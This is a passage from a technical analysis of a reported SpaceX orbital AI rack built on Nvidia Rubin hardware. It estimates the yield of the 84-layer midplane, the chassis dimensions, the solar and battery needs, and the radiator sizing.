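The material is also difficult to work with. Like M9, M10 samples use quartz cloth as reinforcement. Quartz absorbs less of the signal than glass and expands less with heat, but Chu and colleagues report that it costs several times as much as the best glass cloth and lowers the yield, the share of usable boards. For these reasons, Nvidia was considering a return to glass for the boards inside its Rubin trays.

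### Making one board out of 84 layers

A manufacturer starts with thin sheets of laminate coated with copper and etches away all the copper except the traces and ground planes. It stacks the sheets with layers of uncured resin between them, then presses the stack under heat until it becomes solid. For very thick boards, it usually makes several sections this way, then bonds them together. Kessel's 84 layers would divide evenly into three sections of 28, though nobody has reported how SpaceX's suppliers would build the board.

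The layers are hard to align because the sheets stretch and shrink slightly in the press. On a board half a meter wide, a 0.01% difference in size between two layers shifts a copper pad by 50 micrometers. A drill has to hit the right pad on every layer, and the layers can't be moved once the resin has set.

The 5,184 pairs have 10,368 conductors, each with two ends, so the midplane needs 20,736 signal connections, plus more for ground. At 0.1 mm per layer, the board would be 8.4 mm thick. The manufacturer has to drill narrow, deep holes for these connections and line them evenly with copper, even halfway down, where the plating liquid circulates poorly.

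A hole that runs deeper than the layer where its signal leaves has an unused end, called a stub. Part of the signal travels down the stub, reflects off the end and returns. When the stub is a quarter of a wavelength long, the reflection comes back exactly out of step and cancels much of the signal. At 56 GHz, a quarter wavelength in this material is less than 0.8 mm, while a signal leaving halfway through the board could have a stub more than 4 mm long. The usual remedy is back-drilling, in which a slightly wider drill enters from the opposite side and removes the unused copper. The drill has to stop just short of the layer in use, which is only about a tenth of a millimeter from the next one. Reflections are especially harmful in NVLink 6 because the chip that sends the signal also receives on the same pair.

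A serious defect in any layer can ruin the entire board. If each layer has the same chance of being good, and defects in different layers are independent, the yield is that chance multiplied by itself once for every layer. With 99.5 percent good layers, an 84-layer board has a yield of 0.995⁸⁴, or about 66 percent. Small changes in the assumed quality of a layer make a large difference:

| Chance that one layer is good | 78 layers | 84 layers | 156 layers |
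|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 92% | 92% | 86% |
| 99.5% | 68% | 66% | 46% |
| 99% | 46% | 43% | 21% |

These figures are illustrations, since no manufacturer has published its defect rates for such boards. The formula also assumes that layers fail independently, which is doubtful. A badly adjusted press may spoil many layers of one board at once, so more boards would come out intact than the formula predicts. Manufacturers can also inspect individual layers before pressing them and discard the bad ones cheaply. Failures that appear afterward, in alignment, drilling and plating, are more expensive.

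The holes can affect the yield as much as the layers. If one signal connection in 100,000 fails, only about 81 percent of boards will have all 20,736 working. Combining this with the 66 percent yield from the layers would give an overall yield of about 53 percent.

Board size also affects yield, because a larger sheet has more places for a defect. If the 99.5 percent figure applied to a board of one square meter, halving the area would raise the chance that each layer is good to about 99.75 percent, and the yield of an 84-layer board from 66 to 81 percent. Comparing boards by layer count alone can therefore be misleading.

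### The trouble with Kyber's midplane

Nvidia's Kyber rack is the closest precedent, and it is a discouraging one. In July, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber was delayed by more than a year and said that its midplane "remains challenging" to manufacture, as quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*. Li (2026) treats Nvidia's reply as a denial in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*. Even if the schedule holds, SemiAnalysis's account of the technical difficulty is plausible, given what the board has to do.

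Tom's Hardware described the Kyber board as having 78 layers, made from three 26-layer sections, and an area of nearly a square meter. Its impedance has to stay within 5 percent of the target. 龙 adds in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料* that the board combines M9 laminate and quartz cloth with PTFE (Teflon), and that its traces and the gaps between them are at most 25 micrometers wide. Traces that narrow would lose several times as much signal as the 0.1 mm ones in the calculation above, so they are very unlikely to be this narrow over long distances.

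When SemiAnalysis compared Kessel with Kyber in November, however, it gave the Kyber midplane 156 layers, exactly twice 78. None of the reports explains the difference, but SemiAnalysis had written in March that each Kyber rack has two midplanes, one for each group of 18 compute trays. Most likely, 78 is the number of layers in one board and 156 is the total for the rack.

The wiring supports this. Each group of 18 Kyber trays holds 72 GPUs, and each GPU uses 72 pairs, so one Kyber midplane carries 5,184 pairs, the same number as in Kessel. Two boards that carry the same number of pairs at the same speed should need a similar number of layers, and 78 is much closer to Kessel's 84 than 156 is.

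One good argument against this reading is that SemiAnalysis presented Kessel's lower layer count as a manufacturing advantage, which makes little sense if Kessel's board has 84 layers and a single Kyber board has only 78. The firm had also warned in March that Nvidia would redo the prototype for Rubin Ultra, so a later version may have had a single 156-layer board. It still seems more likely that 156 is the total for two boards, but SemiAnalysis could easily clarify this.

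### Would Kessel's board be easier to make?

If a Kyber board really has 156 layers, Kessel's is much simpler. If 99.5 percent of layers are good, the yield rises from 46 percent for Kyber to 66 percent for Kessel, and the manufacturer has to start about 1.5 boards for each good one instead of 2.2. If a Kyber board has 78 layers, Kessel's yield is slightly worse. Kessel would then be half a Kyber rack, with one difficult board instead of two, and its smaller size would have done little to make that board easier to manufacture.

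Kessel might still have shorter traces, a smaller board or a better laminate. The reported area of Kyber's midplane, one square meter, doesn't help much with the comparison because it is about the full height and width of a rack's interior and could also be the total for two boards. M10 laminate would reduce signal loss somewhat, but it is newer and manufacturers have less experience with it.

Kessel may be harder to engineer than Kyber in one respect. SemiAnalysis found that Kyber still uses short copper cables inside its switch trays, between the switch chips and the midplane, because the distance is too great for traces. The Vera Rubin NVL72's switch trays have no such cables for NVLink. If SpaceX keeps those trays and replaces the cartridges with a midplane, the signal will travel through circuit boards all the way from the GPU to the switch. SpaceX could add short cables in the trays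 as Nvidia did, but that would bring back some of the assembly work that the midplane is supposed to remove.

SpaceX has an advantage as its own customer. Nvidia had considered a less ambitious alternative to Kyber, two ordinary 72-GPU racks back to back and joined by copper. According to 龙, Nvidia canceled the plan because cloud companies objected to the odd layout and the work of maintaining it. SpaceX only has to persuade its own data-center staff to accept an unusual rack, and it can design its buildings around the rack.

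Nvidia's announcement of the cableless Kyber Galaxy is the best evidence that some version of the idea works, since Nvidia would probably not have given a launch year if it had no way to connect the trays. But a company can build a handful of spacecraft even if most of its boards fail. If nine out of ten failed, SpaceX could still equip 20 satellites by making 200 boards. Supplying the 6,000 racks in FUNDA's unverified order would mean starting more than 9,000 boards, even at a yield of 66 percent.

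It therefore seems quite possible for SpaceX to get enough midplanes for its first satellites. Using them throughout its ground data centers in 2027 looks doubtful, because that would require a material that may not yet be in mass production and a kind of board that reportedly set Nvidia back a year.

### Does dropping the cables save money?

Chu and colleagues found that the faster assembly and fewer failures from removing cables inside the compute trays outweighed the cost of better circuit boards. That result does not easily apply to the midplane. The boards inside the trays are smaller, carry slower signals, and replaced loose cables that took hours to install. The NVLink cables already come in four tested cartridges, so replacing them would save much less assembly time.

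ServerNews doubts that the midplane will reduce production costs. It says that depends on whether SpaceX saves enough by dropping the cables and buying its own components to pay for such a complex board. At a 66 percent yield, each good midplane has to cover the cost of making about one and a half, and each failure wastes a large piece of expensive laminate. A bad cable cartridge, by contrast, wastes only a quarter of the rack's NVLink wiring.

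The midplane could still save money if cables cause many faults in service. Chu and colleagues describe reliability problems with the roughly 5,000 cables of the previous generation. A faulty link can interrupt work on all 72 GPUs. A rigid board has no loose cables to bend or scratch, but it has thousands of connector pins, and if a fault is inside the board, a technician may have to replace the whole midplane.

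On the ground, even a one-month delay would probably cost SpaceX more than the cables do, because a rack drawing about 200 kilowatts would bring in $0.5 to $0.8 million a month at the rental prices that Knuhtsen and colleagues expect. In orbit, the space that the board saves may justify a price that would be too high for a data center on the ground.

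## Fitting 72 GPUs into a horizontal 9U chassis

According to an unattributed claim, Kessel fits in a horizontal chassis 9U high instead of a 48U rack, which reduces the height by a factor of 5.3. Nvidia's target for Kyber Galaxy is a smaller reduction, to a third of the ground system's volume and mass. Both figures can be true, but only if the chassis takes up much more floor area than a rack.

The 9U figure has weaker support than the one-third figure. Neither company appears to have published a height, and IT之家's account of the SemiAnalysis post gives the number of trays and the back-to-back layout but no dimensions. The one-third figure comes from the manufacturer, but Nvidia (2026) calls it a target in a technical post, so the finished hardware could miss it. The post also describes an NVLink midplane in Kyber Galaxy, which makes the system even more similar to the reported Kessel design.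 GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) adds that the midplane links 18 compute blades and nine switch blades, the same numbers as in Kessel.

### What fills the ground rack

Each rack unit (U) is 44.45 mm, so 48U is 2.13 meters. The 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays are each 1U high, so they fill 27U. That leaves 21U for power shelves, small switches that manage the equipment, and blank panels, and the mix varies by buyer. In the previous generation, a typical 1U power shelf supplied 33 kilowatts. At that rating, a rack drawing 200 kilowatts needs six or seven shelves, plus spares.

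| Part of the ground rack | Height it takes up | What a satellite could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trays | 18U | Keep them |
| Switch trays | 9U | Keep them |
| Power shelves | About 7U, plus spares (estimate) | Drop the conversion from alternating current; move the rest elsewhere |
| Management switches and blank panels | Up to 14U (estimate) | Move the switches' work to other electronics; drop the panels |
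| Coolant manifolds, power bar, cable cartridges | None, because they stand behind the trays | Shorten the pipes and power bar; replace the cartridges with the midplane |

Power shelves mainly turn the building's alternating current into direct current. Solar panels already produce direct current, so a satellite doesn't need that step. It still needs equipment to hold the voltage steady, but that equipment can sit anywhere on the spacecraft.

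The trays may have room to spare. In notes from Nvidia's GTC conference in March, Lockwood lists four solid-state drives and two or possibly four network adapters in each tray of Kyber, the later ground rack. Such adapters connect a rack on the ground to thousands of GPUs in other racks, so a satellite that mostly sends short answers by laser could probably manage with fewer. The CPUs' memory, which Lockwood notes takes up a lot of the tray, is harder to cut. In the Vera Rubin NVL72, the CPUs in one tray have three terabytes in total.

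Even with everything else gone, 27 trays stacked in the ordinary way are three times too tall for a 9U chassis.

### Three trays in each unit of height

Moving the switch trays behind the compute trays still leaves a stack 18U high, because there are 18 compute trays. To reach 9U, the chassis must also be wider.

Neither company has published the internal dimensions, so the arrangement can only be inferred. Nine switch trays lying flat make a stack of exactly 9U, which suggests that they set the height. The compute trays on the other side of the midplane could then lie flat in two columns of nine. A standard tray is about 0.45 meters wide, so the chassis would be about 0.9 meters wide. Alternatively, the compute trays could stand on edge in a row. At 1U each, 18 of them would take up 0.8 meters of width. But a standard tray on edge would be about 0.45 meters tall, and 9U is only 0.40 meters,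 so SpaceX or Nvidia would have to redesign the trays.

The upright arrangement seems more likely. Nvidia uses it in Kyber, where, according to Tom's Hardware, the compute trays stand vertically in front of the midplane and the switch trays sit behind it. Lockwood's notes describe each half of a Kyber rack as a separate chassis, so one half on its own would be a fairly literal "mini Kyber". GeekRadar's word "blades" is weak evidence for the upright arrangement too, since engineers use it for many kinds of thin server.

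Upright trays would also shorten the signal paths. If the switch trays lie flat, every compute tray crosses every switch tray on the midplane, and the connectors for each pair can sit close together. In the two-column layout, a compute tray at the top would have to connect to a switch tray at the bottom, almost 0.4 meters away. The main reason to doubt that the trays are upright is the midplane's 84 layers, which seem like a lot if the connectors are so close together. But Kyber's midplane reportedly has at least 78 layers, so the crossing layout evidently still needs complicated wiring.

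Nvidia has released a rendering of Kyber Galaxy, a dark enclosure with a silver front plate. The rendering gives no measurements, so it can't confirm a height of 9U. A photograph of the open chassis next to something of known size would be much better evidence.

A chassis 0.8 or 0.9 meters wide wouldn't fit in a standard cabinet, whose opening is about 0.45 meters wide. This matters if SpaceX also wants to use Kessel on the ground. SpaceX could, however, turn the chassis on its side. It would then be 0.40 meters wide and 18U high, with the compute trays lying flat again, and two would fit in one 48U cabinet with 12U to spare. The cabinet would have to be unusually deep. Nobody has reported such a plan, though it would explain why anyone would call the 9U version "horizontal".

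### How 5.3 and 3 can both be right

Comparing 48U with 9U says nothing about width or depth. If the 9U chassis had the same floor area as a rack, its volume would be 9/48 of the original, or 19 percent. To have a third of the volume instead, it needs more floor area:

(1/3) ÷ (9/48) ≈ 1.78 times as much

A cabinet for this kind of system is about 0.6 meters wide and 1.1 meters deep. Multiplying its floor area by 1.78 gives 1.17 square meters. A chassis with that area would be about 1.5 meters deep if it were 0.8 meters wide, or 1.3 meters deep at a width of 0.9 meters. Either depth is reasonable for two sets of trays with a board between them, so the two claims are consistent.

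| What is compared | Ground | Orbit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the whole rack | 48U | 9U | 5.3 |
| Height of the stacked trays | 27U | 9U | 3 |
| Volume, using Nvidia's target | about 1.4 m³ | about 0.47 m³ | 3 |
| Mass | nearly 2 tons | about 0.5 metric tons | 3.5 to 4 |

The heights in orbit are the unconfirmed 9U figure, and the volumes are calculated from the approximate size of the cabinet.

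Someone may instead have compared only the trays and left out the other 21U, as in the second row. That comparison gives exactly 3, but probably by coincidence, because Nvidia's target is for volume and mass rather than height.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Develops Orbital Kyber Galaxy System for SpaceX's 2027 Launch* (2026) describes the box as a third the size of a comparable Kyber rack, but it has probably confused Kyber with the Vera Rubin NVL72, which GeekRadar and TechSpot both use for comparison. The article also gives Kyber Galaxy 32 CPUs instead of 36. If the Kyber comparison were correct, the achievement would be much smaller. Half a Kyber rack would already be enough for 72 GPUs, so cutting the whole rack to a third would save only a third of the space per GPU.

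Nvidia may not need to shrink the trays much to meet its target. The trays fill 27/48 of the rack's height. If they also take up three-quarters of the cabinet's width and three-quarters of its depth, their share of the total volume is:

27/48 × 3/4 × 3/4 ≈ 0.32

The trays alone occupy about a third of the cabinet. The rest is frame, pipes, cables, power equipment and empty space. In principle, the engineers could shrink the rack to a third of the cabinet's size mostly by packing existing hardware more tightly, with switch trays that are wider and shallower than today's. But the trays would leave only about 7 centimeters of depth for the midplane and its connectors, and almost nothing for coolant pipes or the enclosure walls, so it looks like the trays will need some trimming.

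The numbers don't work if the one-third target is for the 9U chassis at the original floor area. On the most extreme reading of the 9U claim, the chassis would have the width and depth of a normal rack but only 19 percent of its volume, which would require trays about 40 percent smaller than today's. That might be possible with custom boards, but nothing Nvidia has announced implies it.

### Half a metric ton

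Ian Buck told reporters that Kyber Galaxy weighs about half a metric ton and is about three times smaller and lighter than the racks on Earth. That implies a ground rack of about 1.5 metric tons, but Particle.news reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 weighs nearly two tons, which is a little under 1.8 metric tons if those are US tons of 907 kg. Rounding may explain the difference, or Buck could have been comparing against a rack with fewer power shelves or without its coolant.

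The ground rack weighs about 25 kg per GPU, and the orbital version about 7 kg. The orbital rack's 500 kg includes the midplane and enclosure as well as all 27 trays, so the average tray must weigh less than 18.5 kg.

The half ton very likely excludes the radiators, solar arrays and satellite hardware, though TechSpot found this unclear. GeekRadar says that the one-third targets apply to the compute package alone, and Buck compared the half ton with a typical commercial satellite's payload, the equipment it carries to do its job. Some of the saving therefore comes from what the figure leaves out. Removing the power shelves makes the package lighter, but if SpaceX puts voltage converters elsewhere on the satellite, the rocket still has to lift them. Leaving out the steel cabinet and the blank panels does reduce the mass to be launched, apart from whatever brackets the satellite needs in their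 place.

In August, Musk said that the space version would be simpler, cheaper, denser and lighter. Buck's figures support "lighter", but they support "denser" only in the sense of more computing per liter. If mass and volume both fall to a third, the machine's mass per liter stays the same, about equal to water's or slightly higher. The cabling is simpler, but the midplane is not.

### What the tighter packing costs

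Packing the same chips into a third of the space does not reduce the heat they produce, which would average nearly 120 kilowatts on AI1. Water absorbs 4.18 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree it warms. If the coolant is water and warms by 10 degrees as it passes through the chassis, the flow has to be:

120 ÷ (4.18 × 10) ≈ 2.9 kilograms per second

That is about 170 liters a minute, or nearly 10 for each compute tray. A large cabinet would need the same flow but has room for wider pipes. At a given flow, halving a pipe's inside diameter raises the pressure drop along it about thirtyfold. The shorter pipes in a compact chassis offset part of this increase. The designers can also let the coolant warm up more and pump less of it, but the chips would then run hotter.

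The coolant draws heat from the chips through cold plates, which are metal blocks with fine channels inside. The 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and 36 switch chips all need one. Many smaller parts, such as voltage regulators and memory modules, also need a cold plate or a metal path to one, because a vacuum has no air to carry away their heat. The plates have to fit closely over components of different heights, and each one adds mass. SpaceX could avoid some of this by circulating gas inside the chassis, but then it would need fans and a pressure-tight enclosure.

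Power has to come in through the same crowded space. At around 50 volts, which is usual in today's racks, 120 kilowatts requires 2,400 amperes, or up to 130 for each compute tray, and contacts for that much current are thick. At 800 volts, the total would fall to 150 amperes and the contacts could be smaller, but each tray would need extra converters to lower the voltage, which would take up some of the space saved.

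The edge of the tray that faces the midplane is probably the tightest spot. For the four GPUs in one compute tray, it needs 288 signal pairs, or 576 contacts, plus many more for ground. If power and coolant enter there too, they must fit beside the signal contacts on an edge only 0.40 meters long in the upright layout. If they enter at the opposite end, the hoses and power leads are in the way when someone pulls out a tray. The larger Kyber rack has similar conflicts, as Tom's Hardware lists power delivery and heat alongside signal loss as difficulties with its midplane.

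Nvidia also simplified the cooling when it removed the cables inside its ground trays. According to Electronic Design's *Taking the Data Center to the Next Level*, a central manifold replaces many of the separate coolant connections in a Vera Rubin compute tray, and the new layout is more rugged, which is useful on a spacecraft. But the chassis still needs couplings between the trays and the main coolant loop. With one inlet and one outlet per tray, there would be 54 couplings that could leak.

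A back-to-back chassis is also more awkward to assemble, because it needs clear access on both faces. In a ground rack, a technician can slide out one tray from the front and reach the cable cartridges from behind. On a satellite, workers would have to finish installing and testing the trays before the surrounding structure closed them in. If they found a fault in the midplane during testing, they would have to unplug all 27 trays to replace the midplane.

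## Powering and cooling one rack on a satellite

AI1, the first Starmind satellite, would carry one rack between two long solar wings. SpaceX says the satellite would have a wingspan of 70 meters and a deployed height of 20 meters. In June the company said the computer would draw 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat inside the chips, so the satellite needs one set of panels to collect solar power and another to radiate almost as much heat.

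Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing* describes a cooling system that pumps liquid through up to 110 square meters of deployable radiators. The system has spare pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids, tiny grains of rock that hit many times faster than a bullet.

SpaceX has not published the satellite's mass, but it gives a ratio of 70 kilowatts per ton, which implies about 2.1 tons at the peak power of 150 kilowatts, or about 1.7 tons at the average of 120. If Kyber Galaxy weighs half a ton, as Buck said, the heavier estimate leaves 1.6 tons for everything else. Even if all of that were solar panels and radiators, they could weigh only about 2.3 kilograms per square meter, the same as an aluminum sheet less than a millimeter thick. The 1.6 tons must also cover the frame, batteries, lasers and thrusters, which makes the target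 very demanding.

The satellite design has grown since June. *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (Jin, 2026), a Russian article, reports that Musk said in October that AI1's solar arrays would produce more than 250 kilowatts. It also gives a wingspan of over 75 meters. The FCC approved the constellation in November. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives the satellites' size as 70 to 75 meters, a range that includes the June design and roughly matches the October one.

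### How much power the rack would draw

SpaceX published the June figures before it had chosen Rubin. Musk compared the payload with a rack of Nvidia's previous generation, the GB300, which draws about 140 kilowatts. On the ground, a Vera Rubin NVL72 draws up to about 190 kilowatts when tuned for efficiency and about 230 when tuned for speed. The June satellite's peak power is at most four-fifths of either figure, so a Rubin rack on it would have to run below full power. The rack's speed would fall by a smaller proportion than its power, because chips do more work per watt when they run slower.

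Later figures suit Rubin better. In August, when Musk announced the launch date, Buntz (2026) reported an average of 175 kilowatts and a peak of 250 in *SpaceX unveils $100B Louisiana spaceport, targets 175 kW NVIDIA AI system*. Musk's post contains no power figures, so it isn't clear who supplied Buntz's. FUNDA also assumed 175 kilowatts in November. Jin gives an average of 160 to 210 kilowatts and a peak of about 250, with batteries helping to supply the peak.

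Jeff Pu's forecast is much higher. EconoTimes reports that he expects each Kessel rack to average 280 kilowatts and peak at 350 to 400.

The solar panel areas in the table are the power figures divided by 250 watts per square meter, the output Quartz (2026) gives for AI1. That is about 18 percent of the 1,360 watts of sunlight that reach each square meter above the atmosphere.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Average power | Peak power | Solar area for the average | Solar area for the peak |
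|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | SpaceX | 120 kW | 150 kW | 480 m² | 600 m² |
| August | Buntz | 175 kW | 250 kW | 700 m² | 1,000 m² |
| October | Jin | 160–210 kW | 250 kW | 640–840 m² | 1,000 m² |
| November | Pu, in EconoTimes | 280 kW | 350–400 kW | 1,120 m² | 1,400–1,600 m² |
| For comparison | Ground rack | Varies with the work | 190–230 kW | – | 760–920 m² |

Pu's average is higher than the most a ground rack draws, which is odd because the same 72 GPUs are harder to cool in orbit. He may have counted the whole satellite, including its pumps, lasers and battery charging. For a Rubin rack in orbit, 175 kilowatts seems the best average to use. It appears in two accounts, lies within Jin's range and is a little below the ground maximum, as one would expect of an average.

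If the 600-square-meter June array filled its whole 70-meter span, it would average about 8.6 meters wide. A 1,000-square-meter array on a 75-meter span would average about 13 meters. The extra five meters of span account for very little of the increase from 150 to 250 kilowatts, so SpaceX must have made the wings much wider, chosen better solar cells, or both. Musk said the new arrays would produce about 20 percent more power than those of the International Space Station, which implies about 210 kilowatts for the station.

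### Sunlight and shadow

Notebookcheck puts AI1 at an altitude of about 600 km, out of the way of up to 100,000 future Starlink satellites. According to Szondy, the FCC authorized altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km, with the upper limit about half the 2,000 km in SpaceX's January filing.

At 600 km, a satellite circles the Earth every 97 minutes. In a sun-synchronous orbit that crosses the equator at noon and midnight, it spends about 35 of those minutes in the Earth's shadow. To stay in sunlight, it has to follow the line between day and night, in a dawn-dusk orbit. SpaceX advertises "continuous solar power", which only makes sense for satellites in or close to this orbit.

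Even a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 km has some shadow. A satellite at altitude h avoids the shadow completely only if the angle between the Sun and the plane of its orbit is greater than

arcsin(R ÷ (R + h)) = arcsin(6,371 ÷ 6,971) ≈ 66°

where R is the Earth's radius in kilometers. The Earth's axis tilts by 23.4 degrees, and a sun-synchronous orbit at this altitude misses the poles by about 8 degrees. Around one of the two solstices these tilts add up to about 31 degrees, which lowers the angle from 90 to 59 degrees. The satellite then passes through shadow on every orbit. This goes on for about three months a year, and the longest passages last about 20 minutes. At the FCC's upper limit of 1,002 km, the season would shrink to under two months and the longest passage to about 13 minutes.

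To keep a 175-kilowatt rack running for 20 minutes without sunlight, the satellite needs about 60 kilowatt-hours of usable battery capacity, roughly what an electric car has. The solar array also has to recharge the battery during the rest of the orbit. With 21 percent of the orbit in shadow, it has to produce

175 kW ÷ 0.79 ≈ 222 kW

whenever the Sun is shining. An array of 250 kilowatts can do this, with a little left for pumps, lasers and charging losses. The same calculation for the June design gives 152 kilowatts, slightly more than its 150-kilowatt array could produce. The June satellite would have had to slow its computer down during the shadow season.

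SpaceX could also leave out most of the battery and pause the chips in shadow. This would reduce computing time by only about 4 percent over a year. Satellites spread around the same orbit enter the shadow at different times, so those still in sunlight could take over the work. But a pause would let the cooling system get very cold.

### From the chip to the radiator

Heat only flows from warmer to cooler objects, so each stage between the chip and space has to be cooler than the one before it. In Kyber Galaxy, the cold plates would pass the chips' heat to the liquid, and pumps would carry the liquid to the radiators. The liquid would warm the radiator panels, which would give off the heat as infrared light. SpaceX also listed vapor chambers and special coatings in its prospectus, according to Buntz. A vapor chamber is a flat, sealed metal box that spreads heat over a larger area as liquid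 inside it evaporates over a hot spot and condenses elsewhere.

The Rubin generation is well suited to cooling in orbit because Nvidia has removed the fans and cools every chip and networking component with liquid, according to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. Lenovo's version of the previous rack has 118 kilowatts of liquid cooling and 18 kilowatts of air cooling, and in a vacuum there would be no air to carry away those 18 kilowatts. Since almost all of the Rubin rack's heat already goes into a liquid, SpaceX mainly has to replace the equipment that removes heat from that liquid.

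Moving the heat takes little power. At 175 kilowatts, the rack would need about 4.2 kilograms of water per second, up from 2.9 at 120 kilowatts. Pumps that are 50 percent efficient would use about 2.5 kilowatts to push that much water through a loop with a pressure drop of three atmospheres, which is less than 2 percent of the rack's power.

Cold may be more of a problem than pumping, because a radiator keeps losing heat when the computer stops. If the coolant, chips and panels together had the heat capacity of 300 kilograms of water, the loop would cool from 45 °C to 0 °C in about 15 minutes, which is shorter than the longest passages through the Earth's shadow. SpaceX has not announced which coolant it will use. To prevent freezing, it could add antifreeze, choose a coolant other than water, install heaters or keep the chips partly busy.

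The solar panels absorb much more sunlight than they turn into electricity, but they radiate the excess as heat from their front and back, so it doesn't add to the load on this loop.

### How large the radiators have to be

The power that a surface radiates follows the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the power in watts, and A is the total radiating area in square meters, counting each face separately. T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of a perfect radiator's output that the surface emits at the same temperature, about 0.9 for a good coating. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. Because power depends on the fourth power of temperature, a slightly warmer radiator sheds a lot more heat.

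A flat panel with space on both sides has two radiating faces, so 110 square meters of panel would have 220 square meters of radiating surface. For 175 kilowatts, ignoring sunlight and heat from the Earth, the temperature has to be

T = (175,000 ÷ (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 220))^¼ ≈ 353 K, or 80 °C

NVIDIA says Rubin hardware accepts coolant at up to 45 °C. A two-sided panel with a surface at that temperature emits about 523 watts per square meter from each face, or 1,046 watts per square meter of panel. The last column of the table gives the panel area needed at 45 °C for each power figure.

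| Power | Temperature with 110 m² of two-sided panel | Temperature if 110 m² counts both faces | Panel area needed at 45 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kW (June average) | 48 °C | 109 °C | 115 m² |
| 150 kW (June peak) | 67 °C | 131 °C | 143 m² |
| 175 kW (August average) | 80 °C | 147 °C | 167 m² |
| 250 kW (August peak) | 113 °C | 186 °C | 239 m² |
| 280 kW (Pu's average) | 124 °C | 199 °C | 268 m² |
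| 350–400 kW (Pu's peak) | 147–161 °C | 227–244 °C | 335–383 m² |

SpaceX does not seem to have said whether the 110 square meters count one face of the radiator panels or both, but one face is much more likely, given the temperatures the radiators would need. If the figure counts one face, the radiators would have to run at 48 °C to shed the June average of 120 kilowatts, which is very close to what the hardware accepts. If it counts both, they would have to reach 109 °C to shed the same heat, and the coolant returning to the chips would be far too hot. SpaceX's engineers probably chose 110 square meters because that was about enough for 120 kilowatts.

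At 175 kilowatts, the coolant would come back from the radiators at around 80 °C, about 35 degrees above Nvidia's limit. At 250 kilowatts, it would be above 110 °C, hotter than most processors can get before they slow down or shut off.

The figure of 110 square meters may already be out of date. Buntz mentions reports of an enlarged AI1 with radiator panels 30 meters long. If the radiators accounted for the whole 20-meter height of the June satellite, and SpaceX lengthened them without changing their width, the area would grow from 110 to 165 square meters, almost exactly the area needed to radiate 175 kilowatts at 45 °C. The assumption about the shape is a guess, but the match suggests that SpaceX enlarged the radiators along with the power.

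These areas are also somewhat too small, because they leave out the infrared light the Earth gives off. At 600 km, a radiator edge-on to the Earth absorbs enough of it to cancel about a tenth of what the radiator emits at 45 °C, so 175 kilowatts needs about 185 square meters. In direct sunlight, even a white coating that absorbs only a fifth of the light would take in about 270 watts per square meter, more than half of what the face emits. GeekRadar, citing NASA's guide to spacecraft cooling, explains that a radiator works best when it faces cold space instead of the Sun or a warm surface. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the Sun stays on nearly the same side of the satellite, so radiators at right angles to the solar wings can stay edge-on to the Sun all year.

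### Running hotter

Musk has proposed running the chips hotter. Buntz quotes him saying in February that raising the operating temperature by 20 percent, measured in kelvins, would halve the mass of the radiators. The arithmetic is right. The heat a radiator emits per unit area rises with the fourth power of its temperature, and 1.2⁴ is about 2.07, so the radiator would need about half the area and weigh roughly half as much.

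But a 20 percent increase in kelvins is large. It would take the radiators from 45 °C (318 kelvins) to 109 °C (382 kelvins), and the chips would have to be hotter still for heat to flow out of them. SpaceX might manage this one day with processors of its own design, but Kyber Galaxy uses Nvidia's Rubin chips, and Nvidia has not announced a version that accepts coolant anywhere near that hot. A smaller increase is more realistic for the first satellites. Raising the radiators from 45 to 60 °C would cut the area needed to radiate 175 kilowatts from 167 to about 139 square meters.

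A heat pump, which works like a refrigerator, could keep the chips cool while the radiators run hot. Cooling a 175-kilowatt rack with 110 square meters of radiator panel would take about 75 kilowatts, assuming a heat pump half as efficient as physics allows. The radiators would have to shed 250 kilowatts at 113 °C, and the rack and heat pump would use the entire output of the October solar array. SpaceX presents the absence of chillers, which are large heat pumps, as an advantage of its satellites, so it evidently plans to use larger radiators instead.

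Short power peaks are easier to handle than the table suggests. If a rack jumps from 175 to 250 kilowatts, the extra 75 kilowatts first has to warm the coolant, chips and panels. If these together store as much heat per degree as 300 kilograms of water, they would warm by about 3.6 degrees a minute, so a margin of 10 degrees would last about three minutes. AI chips often jump in power for seconds or less as they move from one step of a calculation to the next, which would barely affect the radiators. The radiators only have to be large enough for the average power over several minutes, but a rack that ran at 250 kilowatts for an hour would need radiators that could shed the full 250 kilowatts.

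### Comparison with the International Space Station

Tom's Hardware, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that the International Space Station's main external cooling system cost up to $500 million and sheds about 70 kilowatts from 422 square meters of radiator. That is about 166 watts per square meter. The June version of AI1 would shed 120 kilowatts from 110 square meters, or 1,090 watts per square meter, 6.6 times as much.

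Part of the gap comes from temperature. The station's ammonia loops run only a few degrees above freezing because they have to cool the cabin as well as the electronics. A surface at 48 °C emits about 1.8 times as much heat as one at 5 °C. The difference widens further because absorbed sunlight and warmth from the Earth cancel a larger share of what a cold radiator emits. The station also moves in and out of sunlight about 16 times a day, and its radiators have to work at many different Sun angles.

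At 5 °C, the formula above gives an ideal output of about 130 kilowatts for the station's 422 square meters of radiating surface, or 260 if 422 square meters is the panel area and both faces radiate. The station's 70 kilowatts is between a quarter and a little over half of that ideal. AI1 should come closer because it would be warmer and have a steadier orbit. But if it reached only half the ideal, a 175-kilowatt rack would need about 335 square meters of panel, three times the area SpaceX gave in June.

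The station's price is less useful for estimating AI1's cost, because the station's builders made a few radiators that had to keep astronauts alive for decades, while SpaceX wants to mass-produce radiators for satellites it can tolerate losing.

### The objections and SpaceX's replies

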